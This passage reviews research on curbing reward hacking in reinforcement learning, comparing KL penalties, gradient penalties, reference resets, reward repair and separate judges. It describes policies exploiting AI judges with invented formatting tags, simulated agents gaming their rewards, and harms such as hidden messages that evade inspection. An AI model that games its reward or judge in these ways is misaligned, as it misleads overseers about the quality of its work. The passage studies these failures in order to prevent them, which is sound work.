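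They trained all three kinds of policy ten times in each of four simple games and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the better policy first. In a game about collecting diamonds instead of rocks, no weight did. In the others, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the game, the divergence measure and how they constructed the policies. The test compares three finished policies, so it doesn't show what policy training with the penalty would produce. One of the games involves watering tomatoes, a task on which Laidlaw and colleagues' method did well, so the results probably depend heavily on the reference policy.

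Limiting situations addresses only errors in the reward. It takes the base policy as given, so the imitator's mistakes and the demonstrator's faults remain.

### Flat rewards and moving references

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises the size of the gradient instead of distance from a starting point. The size of the gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as training adjusts the network. The paper argues that many reward errors are sharp peaks, where a slight change to a reply makes its score jump but hardly affects its quality. The penalty steers the policy towards flatter regions, where the reward should be more accurate if true quality varies smoothly.

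The paper also tests reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, so the policy can move away from the base model in stages. In theory, each round multiplies a reply's probability by exp(R/β) again, so n rounds have the same solution as one round with a penalty of β/n. For example, ten rounds with β at 1 would allow as much change as one round with β at 0.1. In practice, resets did better than lowering β, which the researchers attribute to flatter solutions. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

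The direct penalty on the gradient gave these results for Qwen 2.5 models:

| Training | Win rate on general instructions, 3B | Accuracy on GSM8K with an AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% |

In the last column, a small language model scored each solution against the correct answer. Without a KL penalty, policies learned to get undeserved high scores from such judges by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented most of this damage, so keeping a policy close to its starting model can help even when it guarantees little.

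The gradient penalty addresses only sharp reward errors. The researchers warn that it could favour a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong. For example, if a judge scored flattery highly however it was worded, the reward might be quite flat across flattering responses.

### Repairing the reward

Developers can also correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. In the paper's traffic simulation, the original reward is average speed, so self-driving cars learn to block a motorway's on-ramp to keep the main road moving.

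The method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It fits the correction to these preferences and repeats. The method is designed to leave the reward unchanged where the original reward ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

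In this method, the reference policy supplies comparisons but does not limit how far training can go. The method worked even with a randomly initialised reference. In four simulations with three runs each, it matched or beat every alternative, including the best penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. After only two corrections, it led in three simulations and tied in the fourth, which modelled traffic. The preferences came from the true reward function with some random noise, so the experiments do not show how well people would make these comparisons, particularly between glucose records with 5,760 steps. In the glucose simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

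*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overestimating, without new feedback. Policies trained on this cautious reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though they moved far from the starting model. This method addresses only reward errors, whereas reward repair can also address the gap between common and acceptable conduct, provided that people judge whether behaviour is acceptable and not just whether it is normal. Neither method makes the base model's probabilities more accurate.

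### A separate judgement of acceptability

A separate judge, such as a person, a language model with written rules or a probe of the network's internal states, can distinguish donating a kidney from selling fake cancer medicine, even though both are rare. It can also flag common wrongdoing. The experiments with moral stories suggest that such a judge adds information beyond the probabilities, because the tuned Mistral model favoured moral actions much more strongly when asked about them than in the probabilities it assigned to them.

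A judge protects much less once a policy trains against it. Suppose a bad act has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, and a judge misses 1% of such acts. If nothing optimises against the judge, it makes undetected bad acts 100 times rarer, lowering their chance to 1 in 100 million. But a policy trained to exploit the judge's mistakes can still commit undetected bad acts every time. This takes only ln(100), or about 4.6, more nats of divergence from the base model than it would with no judge. If the policy's divergence is limited to 1 nat, the judge lowers the highest possible chance of an undetected bad act only from 9.5% to 6.8%.

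Optimisation badly exploited the small judge on GSM8K. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could also exploit the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward in their chat experiment, so they did not train a policy on it for comparison.

Opryshko and colleagues use a learned judge differently, to decide which experiences a policy may learn from. For each surprising reward, their method predicts how the policy would behave after learning from that experience and how it would behave without it. It rejects the experience if the judge scores the first behaviour lower. In seven simulated tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward. But the judge first needs examples without cheating, and if it has already learned to give high scores to the wrong thing, the method will accept experiences that teach cheating. In the tomato game, a bucket makes every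 tomato look watered, and the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that this illusion did not affect.

Some harms cannot be found by inspecting an output, however good the judge. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that this is true of certain hidden messages and planted security flaws, so their method compares probabilities instead. An image with a hidden card number looks normal, but the ordinary sources would almost never have produced that exact image. Probability and judgement therefore catch different failures, and it is harder for a policy to pass both checks than either one alone.

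Developers can keep a judge more useful by leaving it out of training and using it only as a final check. But if they retrain a model every time it fails and release the first version that passes, they are still selecting for models that the judge passes by mistake.
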